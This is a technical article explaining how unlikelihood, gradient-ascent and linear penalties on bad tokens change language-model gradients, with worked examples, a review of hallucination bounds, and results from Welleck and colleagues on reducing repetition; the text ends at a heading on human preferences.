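# Training language models on good and bad examples: likelihood losses with penalties

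## Why training on good examples alone leaves some bad text likely

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually train one by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the model to make a collection of example texts more probable. Likelihood losses with penalties extend this method. A loss is the number that training reduces, and these losses combine a term that raises the probability of good examples, given their context, with a term that lowers the probability of bad examples. Bad examples can be repeated words, offensive replies, wrong answers, or answers that human raters liked less than an alternative.

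The best-known losses that penalise bad examples differ mainly in the form of the penalty. Unlikelihood training adds a separate penalty on each bad token. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) proposed it to reduce repetitive output. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) widens the gap in log-probability between a good answer and a bad one. ExMATE penalises an average of the token probabilities in a bad answer. *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (Tuan and Wang, 2024) compares all three. Whether any of them is worth adding depends first on how maximum likelihood already affects bad text, and it does so more than its usual description suggests.

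A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In next-token prediction, the model uses the tokens so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. To generate text, greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities.

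The maximum-likelihood loss is the average of minus log p over the tokens of the good examples. Gradient descent reduces it by repeatedly calculating how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters and moving every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining does this on a very large general corpus to produce a base model. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller, chosen set, such as prompts with good replies. Perplexity is the exponential of this average loss, usually measured on text held out of training. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

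### What one update does

Suppose the training text continues with the token g. Writing z for the logits, the loss at that position is

−log p_g = −z_g + log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit z_k is p_k, and the first term contributes −1 when k is g. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, which gives the push on each logit, meaning the change that one small step would make if training could alter the logits directly:

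- push on the correct token g: 1 − p_g
- push on every other token k: −p_k

The pushes sum to zero. Welleck and colleagues write the same result as x* − p, where x* is a vector with a 1 at the correct token and 0s elsewhere.

Maximum likelihood pushes down the logit of every token that the training text did not use at a given position, including bad ones. Many descriptions leave this out. Tuan and Wang, for example, introduce maximum likelihood as the objective that "optimizes good examples probabilities" and contrast it with methods that also penalise bad examples. Their description is accurate about the training data but incomplete about the gradient.

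In an invented example, the context is "The capital of Australia is", the vocabulary has four tokens, and the training text continues with "Canberra".

| Token | Probability | Push | Probability after a step of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| good ("Canberra") | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.221 |
| bad ("Sydney") | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.577 |
| other ("home") | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.151 |
| other ("called") | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.051 |

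The loss pushes the bad token down the most, but only because that token holds the most probability. If the model had given 0.6 to "home", which begins a true sentence about the national parliament, then "home" would have received the push of −0.6. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) describe the way this loss moves probability from other tokens to the target as "indiscriminate".

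The last column shows that the probabilities of "home" and "called" rose slightly even though their logits fell. This happened because the logit of "Sydney" fell much further, and softmax redistributes the probability it lost among the other tokens. Many more updates on the same sentence would drive the probabilities of "home" and "called" towards zero as that of "Canberra" approached 1. In a real network, all contexts share the same parameters, so an update for one sentence also changes the logits in many others. The pushes show only the direction of training at one position.

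### The case for maximum likelihood

Averaging over many updates can separate an error from an acceptable alternative, which a single update cannot do. Suppose the same context occurs many times in the data, and let q_k be the fraction of occurrences in which token k comes next. The average push on token k is then q_k − p_k. If the four fractions are 0.7 for "Canberra", 0 for "Sydney", 0.2 for "home" and 0.1 for "called", the average pushes are +0.5, −0.6, +0.05 and +0.05. The acceptable words now go up along with the good one, and only the error goes down. "Sydney" needs no label marking it as bad, because it goes down simply by never following this context in the data.

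In general, the average maximum-likelihood loss is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model, Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k). This divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions agree. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the divergence, and with unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution, the optimum is the data distribution. Tuan and Wang acknowledge that training can reach the optimum if data and capacity are large enough.

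Under those conditions, and with clean data, a penalty is unnecessary and could pull the model away from a distribution that was already right. Penalties are justified only if the conditions fail or if someone wants a distribution other than that of the data.

### Where the case gives way

Training data is too limited to show every acceptable continuation. Almost every long context in a corpus occurs only once, so the observed fraction is 1 for the token that follows it and 0 for every other token. An acceptable alternative such as "home" therefore can't be distinguished from an error such as "Sydney" by its absence. The probability a model gives to unseen continuations depends on how it generalises from similar contexts. In fine-tuning, where data sets are small, some acceptable text also becomes less likely. Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and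 found that the range of their outputs narrowed, which they attribute to neglect of rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and to forgetting of what the models had learned in pretraining. This narrowing does not necessarily reduce errors, and in some experiments training on correct answers barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones.

A small probability of bad text also adds little to the loss that training minimizes. If a model puts 1% of its probability on errors at every position and distributes the other 99% exactly as in the data, its loss is only about 0.01 per token above the optimum, and its perplexity is 1% higher. Yet if errors occur independently, a sampled text of 100 tokens has about a 63% chance of containing at least one.

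Limited capacity is another problem, and a penalty helps less with it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the two before it. The sentences "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so a trigram model has to give "her mind" the same probability after both. If the two sentences are equally common and "her mind" and "his mind" are the only endings, the model errs at least half the time. A penalty on "his mind" after the first sentence would also make it less likely after the second, where it is correct. A penalty can only change which errors such a model makes, which may still be useful when some errors are much worse than others.

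Welleck and colleagues object that maximum likelihood fits the whole distribution over next tokens, whereas greedy decoding uses only the most likely token. Suppose one model gives the good token 0.45 and the bad token 0.5, and a second gives them 0.4 and 0.3 and splits the rest between two other tokens. The first model has the lower loss (0.80 against 0.92), but greedy decoding picks the bad token from it and the good token from the second. Their other objection is that the loss scores each token after a correct, human-written context, while a model generating text has to continue from its own earlier mistakes. As evidence for both objections, they found that likelihood-trained models repeated themselves far more than human writers do. The first objection applies fully only to greedy decoding and similar methods, because sampling also draws on the rest of the distribution, including its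 errors.

Training text can also contain what developers do not want. The maximum likelihood optimum is the data distribution, including its misconceptions and abuse, so more data of the same kind brings the model closer to reproducing them. Kalai and colleagues list this among the causes of false output and note that later training reduces some of it, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers can also filter the corpus, which stops the loss from raising the probability of unwanted text. Filtering does not remove any probability the model gives that text by generalising from other examples, but a penalty acts on that probability directly.

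### Errors from error-free data

Kalai and colleagues ask how far the problem persists when the training text has no errors. They study hallucination, the output of plausible falsehoods, by comparing generating text with classifying it. A model that generates only valid text must in some sense separate valid strings from invalid ones, so errors should follow where that separation is hard.

The argument starts from a finite set of plausible strings, which divides into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors. The training distribution p gives the errors no probability. The quantity of interest is err, the total probability that the trained model gives to E. Now set a test in which half the items are valid strings drawn from p and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The language model can take this test as a classifier, if a string counts as "valid" whenever the model's probability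 for it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Let err_iiv be the fraction of items that this classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the strings above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them.

The proof bounds the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting error strings. The classifier accepts a string only if the model gives it probability above 1/|E|, so the fraction of error strings it accepts is at most the total probability the model gives to those accepted strings. The second is rejecting valid strings. The training distribution puts at most δ more probability on the rejected strings than the model does. Of the model's probability on rejected strings, at most |V|/|E| is on valid strings,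 because each has probability at most 1/|E|, and the rest is on error strings. Adding the two bounds shows that twice the misclassification rate is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, where err is the model's total probability on error strings.

The term δ is a weak measure of calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. Maximum likelihood tends to make δ small. When δ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all strings above the threshold by a suitable single factor and renormalising reduces the loss. A model that is flexible enough to make this adjustment but still has a nonzero δ has therefore not finished training.

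The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. For an idealised version of this case, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, minus some correction terms. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. One correction term is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, or 0.12 for a million examples and 0.015 for a hundred million, so the bound is informative only for large data sets. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, the forerunner of this work, Kalai and Vempala (2024) found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce errors about facts that recur often or about systematic facts such as those of arithmetic.

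Some of the assumptions are harmless. Errors in the training data would be expected to make the model produce more errors, so leaving them out keeps the bound conservative. The requirement that errors vastly outnumber valid strings matters more. For a true-or-false question, |V|/|E| is 1, so the inequality gives no useful bound and Kalai and colleagues need a separate theorem.

Kalai and colleagues do not analyse a penalty loss. They use labelled errors only in the test, to measure a model already trained by maximum likelihood. Those errors are random, whereas developers usually choose the bad examples for a penalty because the model assigns them high probability. But the inequality holds for any model, however it was produced, so it also applies to models trained with a penalty. A model that makes few errors where valid and invalid text are hard to tell apart must have a large δ. One example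 they give is a question-answer database with a calculator attached, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), states that aligned models should not hallucinate and so should be poorly calibrated. A penalty that reduces errors on facts where valid and invalid text are hard to tell apart has to move the model away from the maximum-likelihood optimum, and worse calibration afterwards does not prove that the penalty failed.

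Moving off the optimum is the easy part. A penalty on one wrong birthday leaves 363 others, and the probability it removes has to go somewhere. The penalty helps if that probability reaches the right date or "I don't know", and the theorem has no bearing on whether it will. (The rest of the 2025 paper concerns a different sort of penalty. Most benchmarks give a wrong answer and an abstention the same score of zero, which rewards guessing, and Kalai and colleagues want tests to deduct points for errors and to announce the deduction in the question.)

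One of several replies, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), accepts that abstention and better calibration help, but objects that they cannot fix errors that come from a wrong internal model of the world. This seems right as a limit on the remedy, but it weakens the theorem less, because the theorem is a lower bound and does not imply that uncertainty is the only source of error.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model can avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They work in the 2024 framework and define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. They show that any innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated, and that a larger corpus does not remove the problem. A model that only repeats its training data avoids it. The result depends heavily on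 the assumption that, given the corpus, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This excludes a model that has learned a rule and applies it to new cases. The assumption also describes a learner trained only on good examples, because once somebody labels an unseen statement as false, the unseen statements are no longer equally likely to be true.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) contains the theoretical result most favourable to bad examples. It treats the valid strings as an unknown infinite language from a known, countable list of candidates. A learner receives random strings from that language, and its output must eventually stay inside the language while covering every string in it that the learner has not seen. With good examples alone, this is impossible for most lists of candidates, at least for a large class of generators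 that includes next-token predictors. Roughly, this is because valid strings can never rule out a larger candidate that contains the true language, whereas a single string known to be invalid can. When the learner also receives bad examples, it can achieve this goal for every countable list. However, the guarantee assumes unlimited data and an algorithm built for the purpose, which is very different from a neural network trained by gradient descent with a penalty in its loss.

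## How a penalty on one bad token moves all the others

A penalty on a bad token doesn't specify which other tokens should receive the probability it removes. The gradient determines where that probability goes, and we can work this out with a few lines of calculus.

Let b be the bad token and p_b the probability that the model now gives it. Three penalties on p_b come up repeatedly in work on bad examples:

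- The gradient ascent penalty is log p_b, which is the maximum-likelihood loss with its sign reversed.
- The unlikelihood loss of Welleck and colleagues is −log(1 − p_b).
- The linear penalty is p_b itself. ExMATE reduces to it when the bad answer is a single token, and the token-level gradients that Tuan and Wang derive for ExMATE are those of the linear penalty.

Minimising any of the three penalties lowers p_b. The gradient ascent penalty falls without limit as p_b approaches 0, so training never reaches a minimum, while the other two approach their minimum of 0. Only the unlikelihood loss grows without limit as p_b approaches 1.

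The form log(1 − p) comes from binary classification. If a classifier gives an item probability D of belonging to a class, it gives probability 1 − D of not belonging, so maximum likelihood on items outside the class minimises −log(1 − D). Word2vec, a 2013 method for learning a vector for each word, used this loss in negative sampling. It trained a classifier to tell pairs of words that occur near each other in real text from pairs in which one word was drawn at random. Tuan and Wang rewrite this objective in the same form as unlikelihood training, and do the same for the discriminator of a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real data from generated data.

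The analogy with word2vec is inexact because a language model's softmax computes every probability from all the logits, so the loss on one token acts on every logit. Word2vec's classifier computes each probability from a single score, so the loss on one pair acts only on that pair's score.

### One direction for all three penalties

Raising the bad token's own logit changes p_b at the rate p_b(1 − p_b), and raising the logit of another token k changes it at the rate −p_b p_k. The chain rule multiplies each rate by the slope of the penalty with respect to p_b. That slope is 1/p_b for gradient ascent, 1/(1 − p_b) for unlikelihood and 1 for the linear penalty. Reversing the signs gives the pushes:

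| Penalty | Push on the bad token | Push on each other token k | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient ascent | −(1 − p_b) | +p_k | 1 |
| unlikelihood | −p_b | +p_b p_k / (1 − p_b) | p_b / (1 − p_b) |
| linear | −p_b(1 − p_b) | +p_b p_k | p_b |

Multiplying the gradient ascent pushes by the factor in the last column gives the pushes in the other rows. All three penalties therefore change the logits in the same direction, lowering the bad token's logit and raising every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The same is true of any penalty f that depends only on p_b, for which the factor is p_b f′(p_b).

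*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives a counterpart for whole answers. It covers losses that depend on a good and a bad answer only through their log-probabilities. For any such loss, the update combines one direction that raises the good answer's log-probability with another that lowers the bad answer's, and the choice of loss affects only the two numbers that scale these directions. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model before training, and r is the ratio of the bad answer's current probability to its probability under the reference model. One loss in the paper's list scales the bad answer's direction by r, as the linear penalty would, and another scales it by r/(2 − r), which resembles the unlikelihood factor. Token-by-token unlikelihood falls outside this result because it gives each token in the bad answer its own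 factor.

In the earlier example, the context was "The capital of Australia is" and the model gave the bad token "Sydney" a probability of 0.60. A penalty on "Sydney", with no likelihood term beside it, gives these pushes:

| Token | Probability | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good ("Canberra") | 0.20 | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.12 |
| bad ("Sydney") | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.24 |
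| other ("home") | 0.15 | +0.15 | +0.225 | +0.09 |
| other ("called") | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.075 | +0.03 |

Now suppose that the model had already learned to avoid "Sydney", giving it a probability of 0.01, and that the other three tokens divided the remaining 0.99 in the same proportions as before:

| Token | Probability | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good ("Canberra") | 0.495 | +0.495 | +0.00500 | +0.00495 |
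| bad ("Sydney") | 0.010 | −0.99 | −0.01 | −0.0099 |
| other ("home") | 0.371 | +0.371 | +0.00375 | +0.00371 |
| other ("called") | 0.124 | +0.124 | +0.00125 | +0.00124 |

The good token gains the most in both tables only because it was already the most probable of the remaining tokens. If "home" had started at 0.20 and "Canberra" at 0.15, "home" would have gained the most.

The most likely remaining token also gains slightly more than its proportional share. In the first table, "Canberra", "home" and "called" hold 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the probability outside "Sydney". After a small step with any of the three penalties, they receive about 56%, 36% and 8% of the probability that leaves "Sydney". When the bad token is already unlikely, this imbalance can become strong enough to take probability from acceptable tokens too and concentrate it on the most likely token. This is called the squeezing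 effect.

### What the factor changes

If training consisted only of a penalty on one token and could change the logits directly, the probabilities would follow the same path under all three penalties, and the choice of penalty would affect only the speed. The differences in speed are large. Starting from the second table, gradient ascent takes about 16 steps of size 0.1 to lower the probability of "Sydney" from 0.01 to 0.001, and unlikelihood takes about 6,000.

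A training set contains many bad tokens with very different probabilities, and the factor determines which ones an update changes most. Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens that are already unlikely. Its push on the bad token is −0.99 when p_b is 0.01 and only −0.01 when p_b is 0.99. Much of the update therefore goes into errors the model would rarely make, and the push doesn't shrink toward zero as the token becomes less likely. This is one reason models trained this way can collapse into unusable text.

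By contrast, unlikelihood's push on the bad token equals −p_b, so it acts mainly on confident errors and almost stops once an error has become rare. The linear penalty's push is strongest when p_b is 0.5, where it equals −0.25, and shrinks to −0.0099 when p_b is 0.01 or 0.99. It is almost identical to unlikelihood for rare errors and to gradient ascent for confident ones.

The two penalties differ when p_b is close to 1 because of softmax. In that range, a small change in the logits barely changes any probability, since the slope p_b(1 − p_b) is close to zero. The slope of the unlikelihood loss, 1/(1 − p_b), cancels the factor 1 − p_b. The linear penalty doesn't cancel it, so when a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 99.99%, the push on that token's logit is only −0.0001.

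### Adding the likelihood term

Let α be the penalty strength, the coefficient on the penalty beside the likelihood term. With unlikelihood, if the good token g and the bad token b belong to the same context, the combined pushes are:

- on the good token: 1 − p_g + α p_b p_g / (1 − p_b)
- on the bad token: −(1 + α) p_b
- on every other token k: −p_k + α p_b p_k / (1 − p_b)

Both terms of the loss raise the good token and lower the bad one, but maximum likelihood pushes all the other tokens down while the penalty pushes them up. The penalty has the stronger effect on these other tokens when α p_b / (1 − p_b) is greater than 1, or equivalently when the bad token's probability p_b exceeds 1/(1 + α), where α is the penalty strength. Welleck and colleagues give the case α = 1, where the threshold is 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.8 when α is 0.25 and falls to 0.2 when α is 4.

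"Sydney", at 0.60, is above the threshold for α = 1. The table compares all three penalties at that strength with maximum likelihood alone.

| Token | Likelihood alone | With gradient ascent | With unlikelihood | With linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good ("Canberra") | +0.80 | +1.00 | +1.10 | +0.92 |
| bad ("Sydney") | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.20 | −0.84 |
| other ("home") | −0.15 | 0 | +0.075 | −0.06 |
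| other ("called") | −0.05 | 0 | +0.025 | −0.02 |

With gradient ascent at α = 1, the pushes on the other tokens cancel exactly, whatever p_b is, because the loss becomes the difference between two logits and the softmax denominator drops out. The linear penalty pushes the other tokens up only if p_b exceeds 1/α, which cannot happen when α is 1 or less.

The threshold applies to pushes and doesn't necessarily apply to changes in probability. Welleck and colleagues write that above the threshold, the gradient raises the probability of each token, but in this example the probabilities of "home" and "called" already rise under likelihood alone. A step of size 0.1 raises the probability of "home" from 0.150 to 0.151 under likelihood alone, and to 0.158 when the unlikelihood penalty is added.

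The extra rise is useful when it protects an acceptable token such as "home" from the likelihood term. But a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, including "Melbourne" and other wrong answers that nobody has listed as bad. Above the threshold, the combined loss pushes these up by the same rule. Below it, the penalty makes little difference to the other tokens. If "Sydney" has probability 0.01, for example, the combined push on "home" is −0.3675, compared with −0.371 from likelihood alone.

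A training set may list several bad tokens for the same position, and their penalties can interfere with one another. Suppose "called" is also on the list. Its own penalty pushes it down by 0.05, but the penalty on "Sydney" pushes it up by 0.075, so together the two penalties raise a token they were meant to suppress. The likelihood term brings the total to −0.025. Welleck and colleagues handle several bad tokens by rewriting the loss as an average of single-token losses with a larger α, which is correct but hides this effect. A penalty of −log(1 − P), where P is the combined probability of all the listed tokens, would avoid the conflict because it pushes each listed token down by exactly that token's probability.

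All of this assumes that the good and the bad token follow the same context. With two complete texts, the contexts differ as soon as the texts do. Tuan and Wang get the same threshold for this case by assuming that the model's next-token probabilities stay approximately equal in the two texts. They checked this on CausalDialogue, a collection of conversations, and found that the gap between the probabilities was small at the first token and grew along the reply, so the threshold is most reliable near the start of a text.

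Two complete texts also share many tokens. "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and "The capital of Australia is Sydney." both end in a full stop, which counts as good in the first text and bad in the second. If the model gives the full stop the same probability p in both, the combined push on it is 1 − (1 + α)p. This is positive when p is below 1/(1 + α) and negative above, so training now moves p towards that threshold. At α = 1, the full stop would end up with a probability of only 50% after a finished sentence. The linear penalty does not hold p below 1 at strengths up to 1, because the combined push, (1 − p)(1 − αp), stays positive until p reaches 1.

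The CausalDialogue dataset is an extreme case of sharing, because the same reply is good after one context and bad after a slightly different one. When Tuan and Wang fine-tuned models on it, ExMATE gave the good replies a lower perplexity than maximum likelihood did. Unlikelihood training gave them a higher one, which is consistent with the resting point.

### The claim that the gradients explode

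Several papers warn that the gradient of the unlikelihood loss explodes, or grows without limit, as p_b approaches 1. Tuan and Wang make this claim about the push on the good token. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, make it about every token except the bad one. They note that the factor p_b / (1 − p_b) is 99 when p_b is 0.99, and conclude that at α = 1 such confident errors could make training diverge or erase what the model has learned. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, write that the penalty "triggers gradient explosions" on confident tokens.

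The factor grows without limit, but it multiplies p_k, which cannot exceed 1 − p_b. When "Sydney" has probability 0.99, the other tokens share the remaining 0.01. In the same proportions as before, "Canberra" has 0.005, "home" 0.00375 and "called" 0.00125. Multiplying these by the factor, now 99, gives pushes of +0.495, +0.371 and +0.124, which add up to 0.99. In general, the upward pushes add up to p_b, so none can be larger than p_b. With several bad tokens at one position, the upward push on any token is at most their combined probability, which cannot exceed 1.

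Mu and colleagues are right that the penalty's push on "home" is 99 times as large as the push from maximum likelihood, but that is because the latter is only −0.00375. The sizes of the pushes on all tokens add up to 2p_b for unlikelihood and 2(1 − p_g) for maximum likelihood, so neither total can exceed 2. The gradient for the model's parameters also depends on how strongly each parameter affects the logits. This effect can be large, but it is equally large for both losses.

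The mistake is easy to make because the slope of the loss with respect to the probability, 1/(1 − p_b), is unbounded as p_b approaches 1. Tuan and Wang express some of their gradients in terms of the slope of the probability, which shrinks to zero at the same rate. They saw no explosion on CausalDialogue and attribute this to the low probabilities of the replies, but the gradient is bounded and could not have exploded at any probability. Pei and colleagues supply the correction in their own appendix, where they derive a gradient on the bad token that increases linearly with p_b and therefore cannot explode.

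The experiments by Mu and colleagues also leave the question open. The researchers set α to 0.0001 to counteract the supposed explosion and compared it with two larger values on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model solved 35.4% at 0.0001, 26.7% at 0.0003 and 30.2% at 0.0005. On AIME 2025 the figures were 26.7%, 15.0% and 24.8%. The smallest value did best, but the middle one did worst, which suggests that chance differences between training runs played a part. At α = 0.0003 the penalty cannot push any logit by more than 0.0003, so an explosion did not cause the lower scores there.

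### What survives of the worry

Unlikelihood pushes hardest on the tokens the model is most confident about, and many of these are harmless. Suppose the bad example is "The capital of Australia is Sydney." and the model gives "Sydney" 0.60 and the full stop 0.99. If every token counts as bad, unlikelihood pushes the full stop down by 0.99 and "Sydney", the error, by 0.60. The linear penalty pushes the full stop down by 0.0099 and "Sydney" by 0.24.

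Maximum likelihood on good texts does little to offset this at first. Its push on a full stop that already has probability 0.99 is only +0.01, and grows only as the full stop loses probability. This is a better reason for a small α than the risk of an explosion. If a token occurs equally often in good and bad texts and in similar contexts, its probability settles at 1/(1 + α), which is 0.5 at α = 1 but 0.9999 at α = 0.0001. However, such a small α also makes the push on real errors very weak.

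Pei and colleagues change the shape of the penalty instead. They argue that tokens with a probability above 0.9 are mostly punctuation, prepositions and fixed phrases, and they apply the sigmoid function to the unlikelihood loss, which turns it into 1/(2 − p_b). The push on the bad token becomes −p_b(1 − p_b)/(2 − p_b)². Like that of the linear penalty, it fades at both ends, but its peak is at a probability of two thirds and is only half as high. (They also scale the penalty on each token by how much a prompt to reason carelessly raises that token's probability.)

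A penalty that fades at high probability has little effect on confident tokens, whether they are errors or harmless punctuation. It also protects a harmless token less once that token starts to lose probability. With the linear penalty, the push on a full stop grows from −0.0099 at probability 0.99 to −0.21 at 0.70. The better penalty depends on how precise the labels are. If they mark the exact tokens that are wrong, unlikelihood is the better fit, because high confidence makes an error worse and unlikelihood pushes hardest on confident tokens. If a label covers a whole text, most of the confident tokens in it are probably harmless, and the linear or sigmoid form is safer.

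The unlikelihood loss is unbounded, unlike its gradient, and this can cause numerical errors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a probability rounds to 1 if it is above about 0.998 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, or above about 0.99999997 in the standard 32-bit format. A program that then subtracts p_b from 1 takes the logarithm of zero, and the loss becomes infinite. The chain rule multiplies an infinite slope by zero, which gives an undefined result that can corrupt every parameter in the update. Programmers can prevent this by setting a minimum value for 1 − p_b, but the gradient is zero wherever the minimum applies, so the penalty does not correct the most confident errors. Computing log(1 − p_b) from the logits avoids both problems. The program sums the exponentials of the other tokens' logits, takes the log, and subtracts the log of the same sum over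 all tokens.

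## Unlikelihood training against repetition

Welleck and colleagues developed unlikelihood training to stop language models from repeating themselves. They first trained a transformer language model by maximum likelihood on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words, using whole words as tokens. The model then continued 50-token prefixes from held-out articles for 100 tokens each, using greedy decoding. On average, 44% of the 4-grams (runs of four consecutive tokens) in a continuation were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. Some continuations repeated one word, such as "Portuguese", while others repeated a whole sentence or reused the same sentence frame with new dates.

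The model also overused common words. Its top predictions on validation text included about 11,600 distinct words, whereas the text contained 18,900.

### Earlier words as bad tokens

The token-level version of the method works on ordinary, unlabeled training text. At each position, the bad tokens are all those that occurred earlier in the text, except the one that comes next. The loss adds an unlikelihood penalty for each bad token to the usual likelihood term. This also discourages common words, because they have usually occurred already.

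Suppose the training text is "The river runs north to the lake. The river runs north to the sea." If "The" and "the" count as different tokens, the rule gives these bad tokens at four of the positions:

| Correct next token | Bad tokens |
|---|---|
| "runs" (first sentence) | The, river |
| "lake" | The, river, runs, north, to, the |
| "The" (second sentence) | river, runs, north, to, the, lake, full stop |
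| "sea" | The, river, runs, north, to, the, lake, full stop |

A model prone to repetition would give "lake" a high probability where "sea" is correct, and the penalty lowers that probability. The other seven penalties have little effect there, because unlikelihood barely changes the probability of a token that is already improbable.

The rule also penalises legitimate repetition, because it exempts a word only where the text uses it. Almost everywhere else, it treats "the" as a bad token, even where "the" would have been a good choice.

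A short calculation shows the cost. Suppose an earlier word comes next in a fraction q of the texts that share a context, and no other earlier word is plausible there. If the model gives that word probability p, the average loss is, apart from a constant,

−q log p − (1 + α)(1 − q) log(1 − p).

Here α is the penalty strength. The loss is lowest when

p / (1 − p) = [q / (1 − q)] / (1 + α).

The penalty therefore divides the odds of a legitimate repeat by 1 + α. At α = 1, a word that should have probability 0.5 gets 0.33, and one that should have 0.9 gets 0.82. More data doesn't correct this, because the optimum differs from the data distribution.

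Legitimate repeats are common. In the human text that Welleck and colleagues examined, 49% of words had occurred in the preceding 128. Penalties that lower the scores of previously used words during decoding can cause similar damage. In an example from *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a strong penalty turned the refusal "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus".

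### The model's own repeats as bad tokens

The token-level penalty only ever applies after human-written text, so it doesn't train the model to recover once it has begun to repeat itself. The sequence-level version uses the model's own output instead:

1. The model continues a 50-token prefix from the training data for 100 tokens by greedy decoding.
2. A program marks every token in the continuation that belongs to an n-gram which has already occurred.
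3. The unlikelihood loss lowers the probability of each marked token, given the text before it.

About half of the updates follow these steps. The others use ordinary training text and the model's original loss, either maximum likelihood or the token-level objective. Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned models this way for only 1,500 updates, after initial training of up to 150,000 updates.

If the model had generated the two sentences about the river, and the program looked for repeated 4-grams, the bad tokens would be those in bold:

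The river runs north to the lake. **The river runs north to the** sea.

Three of the 13 4-grams in this text are repeats, so its repetition score is 23%. The program marks all six tokens of the repeated stretch, although a writer might have intended the parallel. It doesn't mark "sea" because no repeated 4-gram includes it. Training lowers the probability of the marked words, and most of that probability goes to the alternatives that were already most likely.

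### Results on Wikipedia text

Welleck and colleagues tested the models with greedy decoding and with beam search, which keeps several partial continuations at once (ten in this case) and looks for the most probable one overall. On the test set they found:

| Training | Repeated 4-grams, greedy | Repeated 4-grams, beam | Perplexity | Distinct words, greedy | Distinct words, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
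| maximum likelihood | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 | 10,800 | 9,500 |
| token level | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 | 13,200 | 11,700 |
| sequence level | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 | 13,100 | 18,300 |
| both levels | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 | 15,400 | 19,100 |
| human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – | 19,800 | 19,800 |

The sequence-level penalty reduced repetition more than the token-level penalty did and left perplexity slightly below that of the likelihood model. Perplexity rose by 4 to 5% in the two models trained with the token-level penalty, as one would expect if that penalty makes legitimate repeats too unlikely.

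The paper's headline result is a 97% reduction in repeated 4-grams, from 44.2% for the likelihood model with greedy decoding to 1.3% for the model with both penalties and beam search. The reduction is almost 98% when both models use beam search, but only 87% when both use greedy decoding. The claim of 77% more distinct words also compares different decoding methods. When the methods match, the increase is 43% for greedy decoding and about 100% for beam search.

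Penalising random tokens can also reduce repetition, which complicates the explanation for these gains. In a control experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens in each continuation instead of the repeats. Greedy repetition on the validation set fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, compared with 13.0% when they penalised repeats. A likely reason is that the tokens with the highest probability in a looping continuation are those that continue the loop, and unlikelihood training penalises high-probability tokens most, however they are selected. But the random penalty also slightly reduced the number of distinct words, whereas penalising repeats increased it. When they penalised 90% of tokens at random, greedy repetition returned to 43.4% and the number of distinct words halved.

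The method also worked on a pretrained model. Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned the medium-sized version of GPT-2, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2019, on the same Wikipedia text. Greedy repetition fell from 50.6% to 46.0% with likelihood alone and to 4.2% with sequence-level fine-tuning. Sequence-level fine-tuning also lowered perplexity from 20.75 to 18.49, so their description of language modelling quality as maintained is true relative to the original model, but likelihood alone lowered perplexity further, to 15.82. Part of that gap may arise because sequence-level fine-tuning used only about half its updates for likelihood.

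### What human readers preferred

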